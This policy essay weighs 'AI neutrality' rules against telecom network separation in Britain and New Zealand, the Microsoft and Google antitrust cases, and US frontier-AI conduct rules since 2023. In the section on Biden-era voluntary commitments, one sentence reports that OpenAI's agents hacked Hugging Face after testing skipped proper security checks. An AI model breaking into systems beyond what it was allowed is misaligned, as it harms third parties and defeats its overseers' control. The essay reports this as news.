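The draft's definition of a foundation model is too broad. It sets no minimum size and would cover almost any machine-learning system that turns inputs into outputs, including a spam filter. The security exception has a more serious mistake. It says that nothing in the law requires a company to protect against fraud or respond to security incidents, when the drafters presumably meant that a company may refuse customers for those reasons. Under the current text, Anthropic would have to argue that its restricted release of Mythos Preview, the model with unusual cybersecurity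 skills, was a "reasonable" form of discrimination.

It would also be difficult to compare what outside customers pay with what a company's own product pays. Anthropic's Claude Code team may not pay for using Claude, so there may be no internal price to compare with what other coding tools pay. Computer II solved this problem by making AT&T's subsidiary buy transmission at the published rates. A neutrality law could do the same by requiring a model company to put its applications in a subsidiary that buys access on public terms. That would bring back the duplicated staff and slower product development that the FCC complained about in 1986.

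### The legal form AI neutrality would need

Ramzanali and Rajan consider four ways to create these duties: an act of Congress, an FTC rule, court orders in antitrust cases and voluntary promises. They prefer an act of Congress. Voluntary promises would be the weakest, since companies have little reason to make them without political pressure. Antitrust cases are slow and would bind one company at a time. Brookings adds that American law often allows even a monopolist to refuse to deal with a competitor.

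An FTC rule would have the same weaknesses as the net neutrality rules. Ramzanali and Rajan expect lawsuits over whether the FTC's power to stop "unfair methods of competition" covers such a rule. After *Loper Bright*, judges would decide that question without deferring to the agency, and they could strike the rule down, as a court did with the 2024 net neutrality order. Even if the rule survived, a later FTC could repeal it through the usual procedure.

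A statute would last longer only if Congress made the important choices itself. The 1996 act's definitions left enough doubt about broadband for the FCC to keep changing its position. The draft avoids this by applying the duty directly to companies that offer foundation models, whereas an earlier bill on large technology platforms would have had the FTC and the Justice Department choose which companies to cover. Congress would also need to withhold the kind of power the FCC has to excuse companies from their duties. Ramzanali and Rajan leave enforcement open but suggest that state attorneys general and private parties could sue, which would matter if the FTC chose not to enforce the duty.

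Ramzanali and Wheeler also suggest state AI neutrality laws. Without clear authority over AI models, federal agencies would struggle to override these laws, for the same reason that the FCC could not override California's net neutrality law. Congress could still override them. In Europe, the Digital Markets Act already forbids large platforms from favouring their own products, but the European Commission recently decided not to extend it to generative AI services. Brookings thinks a new federal law is unlikely in the current political climate, so the first binding AI neutrality rule may well come from a state.

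## Separating the telephone network in Britain and New Zealand

The FCC first required a separate subsidiary for computer services and later replaced that requirement with conduct rules. Britain and New Zealand moved in the opposite direction. Each had a former state telephone monopoly that owned the lines into people's homes and competed with the companies renting those lines. Both countries tried conduct rules, then made the monopoly run its network as a distinct unit, and later separated the network further. Governments changed several times, but none put the businesses back together.

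### BT's undertakings

In Britain, a rival of the telephone company BT could rent a customer's line and connect it to its own equipment in BT's local exchange, a practice called unbundling. In *Separation of Telstra*, Marcus, Wernick and Carter (2009) describe how high fees and a badly designed product kept the number of unbundled lines negligible for years. They wrote for competitors of the Australian company Telstra, who had an interest in the case for separation. But the British regulator, Ofcom, had reached much the same view of BT, and its *Strengthening Openreach's strategic and operational independence* (2016) describes how BT's rivals had faced inferior products, slow development and poor processes.

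Ofcom could have referred BT to the Competition Commission, which had the power to break it up. To avoid a referral, BT offered binding undertakings in June 2005, and they took effect that September. They resembled an American consent decree, except that a regulator supervised them instead of a judge.

The undertakings created Openreach, a unit that took over BT's local lines in January 2006. BT still owned it, but a strict nondiscrimination rule called equivalence of inputs required Openreach to offer rivals whatever it supplied to the rest of BT, at the same price, on the same timescale and through the same ordering process. FiberCop, an Italian network company, also describes a looser rule that requires only comparable service and lets the owner use different systems for itself. That leaves more room to argue about what counts as comparable.

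Openreach also had its own managers, staff and head office. It was not allowed to pass rivals' commercial information to the rest of BT, so if Sky ordered thousands of lines in Leeds, Openreach was not supposed to tell BT's sales staff.

An Equality of Access Board checked that BT kept its undertakings. In about 2010 its members were a chairman, a BT senior manager and three independent members, according to Furmston (2026), who headed the board's support office. The board reported to BT's directors and had responsibilities to Ofcom and the industry, but it could not make policy for any part of BT. If BT broke the undertakings, Ofcom could go to the High Court.

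### Cave's six degrees

In 2006 the economist Martin Cave, in *Six Degrees of Separation*, ranked the ways of separating a network from the businesses that use it. Each degree makes favouritism harder:

1. The company creates a wholesale division to serve rivals.
2. It treats rivals and its own businesses alike, without physically separating anything.
3. It gives the network unit its own premises, staff and systems.
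4. It also ties the unit's managers' pay to the unit's results.
5. It also gives the unit a board with independent directors.
6. It turns the unit into a distinct legal company, which it still owns.

This scale covers arrangements stricter than separate accounts but short of separate ownership. Degrees 3 to 6 are all functional separation, because one owner keeps both businesses.

BT already had a wholesale division before 2005, which put it at 1. Openreach began at 4, since its managers had their own incentives but it had no independent board. (Ofcom's version of the scale counts separate accounts as level 1, so Ofcom called this a 5.)

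### What BT still controlled

Equal access helped BT's rivals. The share of broadband connections they supplied over unbundled lines rose from 2% in 2005 to 40% a decade later. Broadband take-up rose from 31% to 78%, but it was also rising in countries that had not separated their networks. Some observers credited a cut in the wholesale price of unbundled lines, made at about the same time, but Marcus and colleagues think the price cut and the separation worked together. There is less evidence of an effect on retail prices, because companies reselling BT's service had already made British broadband relatively cheap.

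When Ofcom reviewed the undertakings in 2016, it found that the equal-access rule applied only to what Openreach had already built, while BT still decided what Openreach would build. BT's board had to approve any Openreach investment above £75 million, and BT's chief executive appointed the head of Openreach. In January 2015 BT announced a plan for faster broadband, including the technology and the targets, but did not formally consult the rest of the industry until later that year.

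BT was upgrading its copper lines, while Ofcom wanted more fibre running all the way to homes. Only 2% of British premises could get this "full fibre", compared with 60% or more in the leading countries. BT might never make an investment that suited Sky better than BT's own retail business, even if Openreach would have profited from it.

An equal-access rule for cloud computing would have the same gap. Amazon could rent every AI developer the same servers at the same price and still choose its chips and data centres to suit its own Nova models.

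### Openreach becomes a company

In July 2016 BT offered to put Openreach under a committee with a majority of independent members. Ofcom objected that Openreach would remain a division of BT, and that BT's chief executive and finance chief could see confidential plans that rivals had discussed with Openreach. Sky, TalkTalk and Vodafone wanted Openreach to have full control of its budget as well. Ofcom thought this might cost nearly as much as a complete split, largely because the trustees of BT's pension scheme could demand large extra payments from BT if they decided the scheme had become riskier.

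Ofcom therefore chose Cave's sixth degree, a separate company that BT would still own. In November 2016 it said it would start the formal process of imposing this, and in March 2017 BT agreed to make the change voluntarily. Ofcom's *Delivering a more independent Openreach* (2017) explains that the new company, Openreach Limited, would employ 32,000 people and have a duty to serve all its customers equally. The government guaranteed BT's pensions in case BT was wound up, so Parliament passed a law allowing the guarantee to cover staff who moved to Openreach Limited. BT finished the transfer in October 2018, and Ofcom then released it from the 2005 undertakings.

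Cadman (2016), in *Three forms of BT Separation*, thought the two plans differed less than they seemed and doubted that Ofcom's would give BT more reason to invest in fibre. BT's shareholders would still receive the profits from both businesses, and under Ofcom's plan BT would still set Openreach's total budget. BT and Openreach remain closely linked. In November 2026, BT Group announced in *Openreach announces Board and executive changes* that its finance chief would join the Openreach board on 1 December. She still works for BT, which owns Openreach, though a seat on a board with an independent majority gives her less power than the management role Ofcom objected to in 2016.

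### Twenty years of supervision

Functional separation has required continuing work from Ofcom. Ofcom and BT agreed 24 minor changes to the undertakings between September 2005 and July 2016. Since 2017 a special unit at Ofcom has monitored the new arrangements and published regular reports. Even an office software upgrade can require a change to the commitments. BT's *Commitments Bulletin No 30* describes a new financial planning system, due in January 2026, that BT could not introduce without updating an annex.

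The results have been fairly good. Ofcom's *Monitoring of compliance with the new governance arrangements relating to Openreach* (2017, since updated) records few breaches and no new formal investigations in the year to September 2025.

Ofcom still needs other conduct rules. In September 2026 it made Openreach withdraw a discount of up to £9.50 a month for each new full-fibre customer, because rival networks could not match it and still cover their costs (Ingham, 2026, *Ofcom orders Openreach to withdraw £9.50 full-fibre discount*). *Ofcom Propose to Block New Openreach UK FTTP Broadband Discount* (Jackson, 2026) reports that Ofcom had never before proposed to block one of these discounts. A complete split from BT would not have removed the problem, since an independent Openreach would have the same reason to undercut rival networks.

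### Telecom New Zealand's three units

New Zealand's Labour government went straight to legislation. Its 2006 act required Telecom, the country's dominant telephone company, to accept "operational separation", another name for functional separation. *Cloud cover continues*, on nethistory.co.nz, gives the vote as 119 to 2, so the main opposition party, National, must have supported it.

The act required one unit for the local network, at least one for wholesale services and at least one for everything else, such as retail. Telecom complained that this three-way split was more complicated and costly than necessary (Scoop, *Telecommunications Amendment Bill*). The communications minister, David Cunliffe, set detailed requirements in September 2007 and amended them in December, partly to change the incentive rules for wholesale staff. He then rejected Telecom's revised plan (Scoop, *Minister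 declines Telecom’s Separation Plan*, 2008). The separation took effect in March 2008, fifteen months after the act passed. It belongs at about 4 on Cave's scale because it combined distinct units with rules on staff incentives.

### Why Telecom split itself

National won the election that November. In September 2009 the new government announced a scheme to help pay for a national fibre network. It wanted the builders to be independent of the companies selling broadband. Connectivity Business News reports that retailers could take only a minority stake. Telecom could not lead the project while it owned both a network and a retail business.

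Refusing to separate would have been risky for Telecom, because the government could have paid other companies to lay fibre past its customers, and its copper lines would then have lost much of their value. Agreeing gave Telecom's network business, Chorus, about 70% of the fibre scheme. ChannelLife's *Telecom demerger approved* reports NZ$1.35 billion of government money for the whole scheme, so a proportionate share would be about NZ$945 million.

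Telecom also wanted to escape supervision. Its chief executive, Paul Reynolds, complained of regulation that was "more intensive, prescriptive and more detailed" than elsewhere, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Shareholders vote for Telecom split*. The government's 2011 law ended Telecom's separate regulatory accounts and replaced its undertakings with new ones for Chorus. The contents of New Zealand Legislation's *Telecommunications (TSO, Broadband, and Other Matters) Amendment Act 2011* show that it also let ministers approve the demerger's tax treatment.

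In October 2011, shareholders approved the split with 99.8% of the votes cast, above the 75% required. Chorus became an independent listed company on 30 November. The minister responsible, Steven Joyce, called this "voluntary structural separation", according to Converge Digest. It was voluntary in much the same sense as BT's commitments, since both companies expected the alternative to be worse.

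| Date | Country | Arrangement | Cave's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2006 | Britain | BT's wholesale division sells to rivals | 1 |
| January 2006 | Britain | Openreach is a unit of BT | 4 |
| March 2008 | New Zealand | Telecom has network, wholesale and retail units | About 4 |
| November 2011 | New Zealand | Chorus and Telecom are separately listed companies | Above 6: separate owners |
| October 2018 | Britain | Openreach is a distinct company that BT owns | 6 |

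The demerger also changed where Telecom was divided. Labour had put its network and wholesale businesses in different units, but the demerger placed them together in Chorus, according to the Australian Taxation Office (2012). Telecom had spent money on the earlier division, which New Zealand abandoned in less than four years.

### Whether separation delayed fibre

Cave had warned in 2002 that this could happen. A separation designed around copper might fix the boundary at a point in the network that fibre would remove. The network company and its customers would also have to agree on future revenue before construction began, which he thought would be hard. According to Marcus and colleagues, he added in 2006 that regulators should count any "chilling effect" on investment as a cost of separation. They also quote a 2003 OECD report, which warned that the costs of vertical separation are irreversible,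 whereas a government can reverse conduct rules. A government that expects its successor to be hostile might count irreversibility as an advantage.

Ten years after the undertakings, full-fibre coverage in Britain was 2%, which fits Cave's worry. But BT had invested in cheaper upgrades over the same period, and Ofcom thought the country compared well on "superfast" broadband. Ofcom also blamed BT's remaining control over Openreach, which suggests a need for more separation. Neither side can show what BT would have built without the undertakings.

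Coverage then rose quickly, from 6% to more than 60% by September 2024, according to Advanced Television's *Ofcom monitors Openreach independence* (2024), and to about three-quarters of homes a year later, according to Advanced Television's *Ofcom* (2025). Openreach alone reached almost 25 million homes and businesses by November 2026. But Ofcom had also made it easier for other companies to run fibre through Openreach's ducts and along its poles, and it called competition between networks the most effective way to encourage investment. Openreach may have built faster mainly because its rivals were building too.

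New Zealand finished its fibre scheme in December 2022, when fibre was available to about 87% of its population but fewer than half of British homes. Full separation therefore did not prevent rapid investment there, but this doesn't show that separation caused the investment, because the government paid for part of it.

### A threat in Britain, money in New Zealand

No British statute requires BT to keep Openreach separate. The arrangement has nevertheless lasted under Labour, a coalition, the Conservatives and Labour again, partly because Ofcom makes these decisions independently of ministers. BT also knows that Ofcom could reconsider a full split if the commitments fail. If Ofcom became unwilling to carry out that threat, BT could gradually regain influence over Openreach without any vote in Parliament.

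New Zealand's separation no longer depends on that kind of attention. Chorus and Telecom (now called Spark) have different shareholders, and the 2011 law barred Chorus from selling broadband directly to households. National replaced Labour's system, which needed constant ministerial decisions, with one that suited its own fibre plan, and it offered Telecom money to agree. Labour left the split in place when it governed from 2017 to 2023.

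Singapore also used public funding to separate its network. It required the builder of its publicly funded fibre network to be independent of retailers, and later told the telephone company SingTel to cut its stake in the network's owner to below 25% by 2018. Governments would find this harder with frontier AI developers, because OpenAI raised US$110 billion in a single round, far more than the NZ$1.35 billion that New Zealand first offered. A government might have more influence through things AI companies cannot easily buy elsewhere, such as permits for data centres and connections to the electricity grid.

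## The Microsoft and Google cases, where a breakup was sought and not carried out

Unlike BT and Telecom New Zealand, Microsoft and Google fought separation in court. The Justice Department asked a judge to break up one of the two companies in three antitrust cases, the first filed in 1998, and neither company has had to sell a business. The presidency passed to the other party during all three cases, but the new administration stopped asking for a breakup only in the Microsoft case.

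### The order to split Microsoft

The Justice Department and a group of states sued Microsoft in May 1998, when Bill Clinton was president. Nearly all personal computers ran Microsoft's Windows, so most programmers wrote software for it. Netscape's web browser, Navigator, and the programming language Java threatened Windows's dominance because a program written for either could run on many operating systems. Microsoft blocked the main ways Navigator and Java reached users, partly through restrictive contracts with computer makers.

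In June 2000 Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson ordered Microsoft to split into two companies, one for Windows and one for applications such as Word. He suspended the order while Microsoft appealed. On 28 June 2001 a federal appeals court in Washington unanimously cancelled the order, because Jackson had held no hearing on the remedy and had not adequately explained it. He had also talked to reporters in secret, so the court took the case away from him. But the court upheld his central finding that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly.

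The ruling also set a test for breakups that still applies. Judge Amit Mehta discusses it in his Google search decision, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025). To prove that a company broke the law, the government need only show that the company's conduct "reasonably appears capable" of contributing significantly to its monopoly. Nobody can know how the market would have developed without the offence, and the appeals court thought the offender should bear that uncertainty. A breakup requires "a clearer indication of a significant causal connection" between the conduct and the monopoly, so at that stage the uncertainty counts against the government.

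Judge Jackson had found too little evidence that Navigator and Java would already have given Windows real competition if Microsoft had left them alone. The appeals court said that a new judge who doubted the causal connection between Microsoft's conduct and its market position might well decide against a breakup.

### The Bush settlement and the states that refused it

By then George W. Bush was president, and he had said during his campaign that he preferred innovation to litigation. On 6 September 2001 his Justice Department announced that it would no longer seek a split. In November it agreed to a consent decree that set conduct rules for Microsoft. The decree barred the company from punishing computer makers for installing rival software and required it to give other companies the technical information their programs needed to work with Windows.

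The change of president probably explains part of this. The department's new leaders wanted a quick settlement, and a Democratic administration might have held out for stricter conduct rules. But the appeals court had thrown out the breakup order ten weeks before the department stopped seeking a breakup, and any administration would have faced the same causation test.

Nine states and the District of Columbia refused to settle. They didn't ask for a split either, but they wanted Microsoft to license its browser's source code to anyone for free and to report even small investments across much of the computing and telecommunications industries. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly refused both demands in November 2002. She treated the source code demand as structural, so the states had to pass the stricter test, and they failed. Massachusetts appealed and lost in 2004.

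The states had more influence later. Most of the decree was due to expire in November 2007, but Microsoft was years late in producing usable technical documents for its rivals. Several states asked the court to extend the decree. The Bush Justice Department opposed the request, but Kollar-Kotelly granted two more years. After a further extension, the decree ended in May 2011, more than two years into Barack Obama's presidency.

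Critics can point out that Windows still ran on about nine in ten personal computers when the decree expired. But Digiday's *Google, the 'Teflon monopolist,' braces for even more challenges* reports a view that the remedy worked much better than expected and allowed more innovation. In 2007, for example, Google complained that a new version of Windows put its desktop search program at a disadvantage, and Microsoft agreed to make changes. Phones and web services were transforming the industry at the same time, though, so it's hard to know how much the decree contributed.

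### The search case under three administrations

Donald Trump's Justice Department and eleven states sued Google on 20 October 2020, two weeks before Trump lost the presidential election. Another 38 states and territories filed their own suit that December. The Justice Department took the case to trial under Joe Biden, and on 5 August 2024 Judge Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search.

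Google's offence lay in its contracts with Apple, Samsung, phone networks and others. It paid them more than $26 billion in 2021, largely to be the default search engine. The contracts covered the places where Americans made about half of their searches. Google's share of searches rose from 80% in 2009 to 89.2% in 2020.

On 20 November 2024, after Trump had won again but before he took office, the Justice Department proposed that Google sell its Chrome browser and its stakes in AI companies that might compete with search. Under the proposal, Google might also have to sell Android, its phone operating system, if competition didn't improve. Anthropic told the court that it would suffer if it lost Google as an investor.

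In March 2025 Trump's Justice Department dropped its demand that Google sell its stakes in AI companies, citing the risk of unintended consequences, but kept its demands about Chrome and Android. It asked instead that Google give 30 days' notice before investing in AI companies. Federal law already required notice of large deals, and the proposal would have covered small ones too.

### Why Mehta refused to make Google sell Chrome

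On 2 September 2025, Mehta refused to order either sale. About 20% of American searches ran through Chrome, which uses Google by default, so he accepted that the browser helped Google dominate search. But he found that good search results, steady innovation and a strong brand had also helped, and that the government had not tied the monopoly closely enough to the illegal contracts to justify a sale. The government had never alleged that Google broke the law by owning Chrome.

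He also thought a sale would be "incredibly messy and highly risky". Chrome depends on Google's servers, security systems and engineers, and more than 80% of its users live outside the United States, which the case did not cover.

The government's economist estimated that selling Chrome would move about 7% of the market from Google to its rivals, while a conduct rule banning Google's payments for default placement might move 31%. Judge Mehta found the larger estimate too speculative and refused the ban as well as the sale. Under a ban, if Apple kept Google as its default because customers preferred it, Google would save the roughly $20 billion a year it was paying Apple. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and depends on Google's money, feared that a ban might put it out of business.

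Mehta ordered other conduct rules instead:

- Google may not make exclusive distribution deals for Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or its Gemini app.
- It must share some of its index of the web, and some data on what users search for and click on, with qualified competitors.
- It must sell those competitors search results and search advertising while they build their own technology.

A technical committee of five will help the government enforce the rules for six years. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) settled the final wording in a second opinion that December.

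### How AI changed the remedy

No witness at Google's 2023 trial described generative AI as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the 2025 remedies hearing did. Apple's Eddy Cue testified that Google searches in Apple's browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, probably because people were asking chatbots instead.

Mehta extended the conduct rules to AI. Google argued that chatbots were outside the market in which it had broken the law. Mehta replied that a chatbot connected to web search answers many of the same questions as a search engine, so Google could use the same kind of contract to shut out ChatGPT. He followed Kollar-Kotelly, who had made Microsoft share technical information about servers because servers had become a new threat to Windows. Mehta rewrote the definition of a competitor so that OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity, which makes an AI search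 engine, could apply for Google's data.

Competition from AI also made Mehta less willing to impose harsher remedies. A witness at the first trial had called internet search the biggest "no fly zone" in Silicon Valley for investors, but by 2025 hundreds of billions of dollars were going into AI products that might replace it. He therefore hoped rivals with better products could outbid Google for default placement, and said he would reconsider banning such payments by Google if competition did not recover. He refused to stop Google from favouring Gemini in its own products, because Meta puts its AI in Instagram and WhatsApp, and xAI puts its own in X.

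This reasoning relies on a forecast. When Mehta ruled, no rival had taken market share from Google, and he conceded that chatbots were not close to replacing search engines. Montoya (2026) argues in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* that events since then have contradicted this forecast, as Google builds Gemini into its search engine.

Mehta also refused to make Google give notice of its AI investments, because the case involved no illegal acquisition. Since he would not require Google to report even small investments, he probably would have rejected the demand that it sell large ones, which Trump's Justice Department had dropped.

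### Google's advertising business

In January 2023 Biden's Justice Department and a group of states filed another suit, over the technology behind advertisements on websites. Publishers such as newspapers use Google's ad server, DFP, to manage the advertising space on their pages. Google's exchange, AdX, holds the auctions in which advertisers bid for that space. Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in April 2025 that Google had monopolised the markets for both products and had illegally tied them together.

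Trump's attorney general, Pamela Bondi, called the ruling a "landmark victory", and her department kept asking for a breakup. It demanded that Google sell AdX within twelve months, publish the code DFP uses to pick the winning advertisement, and sell the rest of DFP if those steps failed (Rijo, 2026, *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies*).

Brinkema rejected all three on 2 September 2026. According to Montoya, she thought a breakup would be too complex and that conduct rules could do the same job. She accepted Google's argument that courts don't order divestiture for illegal tying, and she criticised the government for not finding a buyer. She also thought AI might disrupt this kind of advertising, although she acknowledged it was less advanced there than in search.

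She had raised some of these doubts during the trial. Digiday reports that she said an obvious buyer such as Microsoft would need its own antitrust review. She also thought nobody could say what the market would look like in three to five years. AdExchanger's *Google Won't Have To Break Up Its Ad Tech Business* adds that she worried about small publishers, who use DFP for free.

One of her earlier findings had also weakened the government's case. Judges are most willing to break up monopolies that companies built by buying others, and Google acquired DFP by buying DoubleClick. But she concluded in 2025 that the government had not shown this purchase to be anticompetitive, as quoted in NewsNation's *Google's digital ad network declared an illegal monopoly*.

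Under her conduct rules, DFP must work with other exchanges as well as it does with AdX, and the tool many advertisers use to buy space may not steer their bids to Google's exchange. The rules last six years, not the fifteen the government requested. The European Commission, by contrast, thinks only a sale of part of Google's advertising business would fix the problems caused by the same conduct (Constantin, 2026, *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*).

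### The appeals

The Justice Department and the states appealed Mehta's remedies on 3 February 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026). Google had already appealed. The court that decided the Microsoft case will hear both appeals, so its 2001 test for breakups will apply.

Google has said it will also appeal the advertising ruling. Digiday's *Pragmatism, not idealism, will determine the fate of Google's ad tech empire* estimated that a full appeal could take 18 to 30 months. The appeal would go to a different court, in Richmond, Virginia, which doesn't have to follow the Microsoft test.

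### Why judges choose conduct rules

The law allows breakups. Mehta cites a 1961 Supreme Court decision that called divestiture the "most drastic, but most effective" antitrust remedy and said that hardship to the company was no defence. However, when a company grew without illegal mergers, courts have usually ordered a breakup only after finding that milder measures would probably fail. Such a company may also be a single organisation with no obvious way to divide it, as Baxter found with IBM. Breakups are also hard to reverse.

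Conduct rules also have the advantage of speed. A court would almost certainly suspend a forced sale during an appeal, while Google could begin following new auction rules much sooner. Vasant (2026), in *Google adtech monopoly decision prioritizes speed to bolster competition*, expects the rules to bring competition faster than a breakup would have. Melamed (2025), in *Appraising the Google Search Antitrust Remedies*, defends Mehta's decision not to break up Google but criticises part of the ban on its contracts. Reason's *Judge rejects Trump administration's plan to break up Google's ad business* (2026) goes further, presenting a breakup as punishment for building the best product.

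The main objection to conduct rules is the one Baxter raised in the AT&T case, that they need constant monitoring. The Supreme Court wrote in 2021 that an antitrust court is unlikely to enforce a detailed decree well from day to day. The Justice Department warned Brinkema that conduct rules would turn the court and the government into "ad tech bureaucrats". Montoya adds that whenever Google withdrew a policy its customers disliked, it found another way to favour itself. Google replied that the government's lead economist had conceded in testimony that good conduct rules, properly enforced, would make a breakup unnecessary. The critics doubt that the rules would be properly enforced.

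These precedents suggest that a lawsuit would be a poor way to impose the separation that the Vanderbilt plan wants. Google built its Gemini models and data centres largely through its own investment, and a court would ask which illegal act had created the combination. Congress could require the separation without proving any wrongdoing.

A judge who found that a shareholding broke merger law could order its sale far more easily than Mehta could have ordered the sale of Chrome. In 1961 the Supreme Court required the chemical company du Pont to give up its large holding in General Motors, a major customer for its paints and fabrics. The court considered divestiture especially suitable when a purchase of shares had broken merger law. Amazon and Google likewise own part of a customer, Anthropic. A plaintiff would still have to show that these holdings threatened competition, and du Pont owned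 about 23% of General Motors, more than either company owns of Anthropic.

### Prosecutors' choices and judges' choices

| Case | Breakup sought before the last change of president | Breakup sought afterwards | What the courts did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Clinton: split the company in two | Bush: none | Cancelled the split before Bush's department gave it up |
| Google search | Biden: sell Chrome and AI stakes, perhaps Android | Trump: sell Chrome, perhaps Android | Refused both sales |
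| Google advertising | Biden: sell AdX and DFP | Trump: sell AdX, and DFP if needed | Refused both sales |

New administrations dropped two demands, the Microsoft split and the sale of Google's AI stakes. Judges had already overturned the split and would probably have refused the sale. Both parties wanted to restrain Google, so the government kept its other demands, which failed in court. The judges' politics don't explain the results either. Reagan appointed Jackson, the only judge to order a breakup, and Democratic presidents appointed Kollar-Kotelly, Mehta and Brinkema.

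Political turnover may matter more during enforcement. Both Google decrees should outlast Trump's presidency, which ends in January 2029, if they survive the appeals. Judge Mehta can strengthen his decree, but he will normally wait for someone to show him that it isn't working. If the next Justice Department loses interest, the states that sued alongside it can still ask the judge to act, as they did over Microsoft in 2007.

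## Conduct rules for AI developers since 2023

The decrees against Google govern how one company competes. Rules on how frontier AI developers test their models, protect them from theft and report accidents have come instead from presidents, state legislatures, the European Union and the developers themselves. The oldest of these rules date from 2023, so they have been through only one change of president, in January 2025. Congress will change hands in January 2027.

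### Biden's reporting order

On 30 October 2023 Joe Biden signed an executive order that made the developers of very powerful models report to the government. Under the text in the Federal Register (2023), the Commerce Department had to collect three things from any company that was training such a model or planned to:

- its training plans, and how it would keep attackers out of the training process;
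- who held the model's weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and how the company secured them;
- the results of "red-team" tests, in which people try to get dangerous behaviour out of a model.

Until the government issued testing guidance, the results had to include whatever the company had learned about biological weapons, hacking and the model's ability to copy itself.

The duties began at 10^26 arithmetic operations used in training, ten times the figure in the Sanders bill, or at 10^23 for a model trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Companies also had to report any computing cluster that could perform 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would take about twelve days to perform 10^26 operations, so officials could expect to learn of the cluster before anyone had trained a covered model on it.

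No company had to pass a test, and the reporting rules did not let officials stop a release. Biden based the rules on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents wide powers over industry for national defence. Congress had therefore authorised the reports but left each president to decide whether to require them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) would have turned the reporting duties into an agency rule. The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, proposed the rule in September 2024 but had not finalized it when Biden left office. If it had, Donald Trump's appointees could not have cancelled the rule immediately.

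The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which Trump signed on 20 January 2025, revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda at once. They included his AI order, number 59 on the list, which had lasted less than fifteen months.

Executive orders can last much longer when later presidents find them useful. Barack Obama declared a national emergency over malicious cyber activity by executive order in 2015, and Biden's AI order later amended it. In March 2025, after three changes of president, Trump told the Speaker of the House that the emergency remained in effect.

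### The safety institute and the chip rule

The Biden administration set up an AI Safety Institute within NIST, the government's standards agency, to write guidance and test models. In July 2024 the institute published guidelines on how developers could prevent misuse of powerful models, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

No statute protected the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration could have closed it. Instead, in June 2025 it renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it a mission with more emphasis on industry standards and national security. The centre continued to test models. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it examine early versions of their models before release, as GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports. The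 centre probably survived because it costs little and cannot block a model's release, so companies had no strong reason to lobby against it.

Biden's Commerce Department published the "diffusion" rule, an export regulation, in its last week. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* explains that the rule would have imposed the first export controls on model weights and required licences worldwide for certain advanced chips. Trump could not cancel it just by signing an order, because it was an agency rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind and replace the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime.

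A year later the rule was still legally in effect. On 12 May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, concluded that an across-the-board decision not to enforce a rule can itself be a rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The department should therefore have submitted its announcement to Congress, which could vote to overturn it. Trump could veto such a resolution, so the finding had little immediate effect. The rule is not being enforced, but until the department completes the repeal, a later president could start enforcing it without writing a new one.

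### Promises to the Biden White House

In July 2023, three months before his executive order, Biden announced promises from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They covered safety testing, sharing information about risks, investing in cybersecurity and marking AI-made content, according to GZERO Media's *Apple signs Joe Biden's pledge*. Sixteen companies had joined by the following July.

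After Trump won the 2024 election, reporters asked all sixteen companies whether they would keep the voluntary AI commitments they had made under Biden. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* reports that Inflection and Scale AI said they would, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. OpenAI and Amazon spoke in general terms about working with the government. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

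This does not show that the others stopped testing. Prem Trivedi of the think tank New America told FedScoop that the commitments were broad and not "game-changing", and many described work the companies were likely to do anyway. But outsiders had few ways to check. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, cites a New York Times report that staff at OpenAI, one of the original seven signers, raised security concerns months before the company's agents hacked Hugging Face. According to emails the newspaper saw, executives had wanted faster testing, and it went ahead without proper security checks.

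A company can also drop a promise without a change of government. Since 2023, Anthropic's safety policy had committed it to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards to handle. In February 2026 Anthropic removed the commitment to pause alone, arguing that the world might be less safe if a careful developer stopped while others carried on. The argument is reasonable up to a point, but it also implies that a company's promise to restrain itself gets weaker as its rivals speed up.

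### Trump's order on early access

By the spring of 2026 the Trump administration wanted to see powerful models before their release. It drafted an executive order, and Trump invited technology executives to watch him sign it on 21 May. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) reports that he postponed the signing while some were still travelling to Washington. Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* attributes the delay to lobbying by Musk, Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks. OpenAI had supported the order.

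Trump signed a revised version of the executive order on 2 June. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the government would develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were "covered frontier models". Developers could then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

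The tests cover only hacking. A model that is unusually good at designing pathogens but poor at breaking into computers would not qualify, whereas Biden's order had covered both. The newer order has no penalty for a company that declines to take part, and its section on frontier models expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for releasing one. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about how the framework worked.

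### The models Anthropic had to withdraw

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not restore them until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its model GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October article in Lawfare describes these events and calls the result a licensing system in practice.

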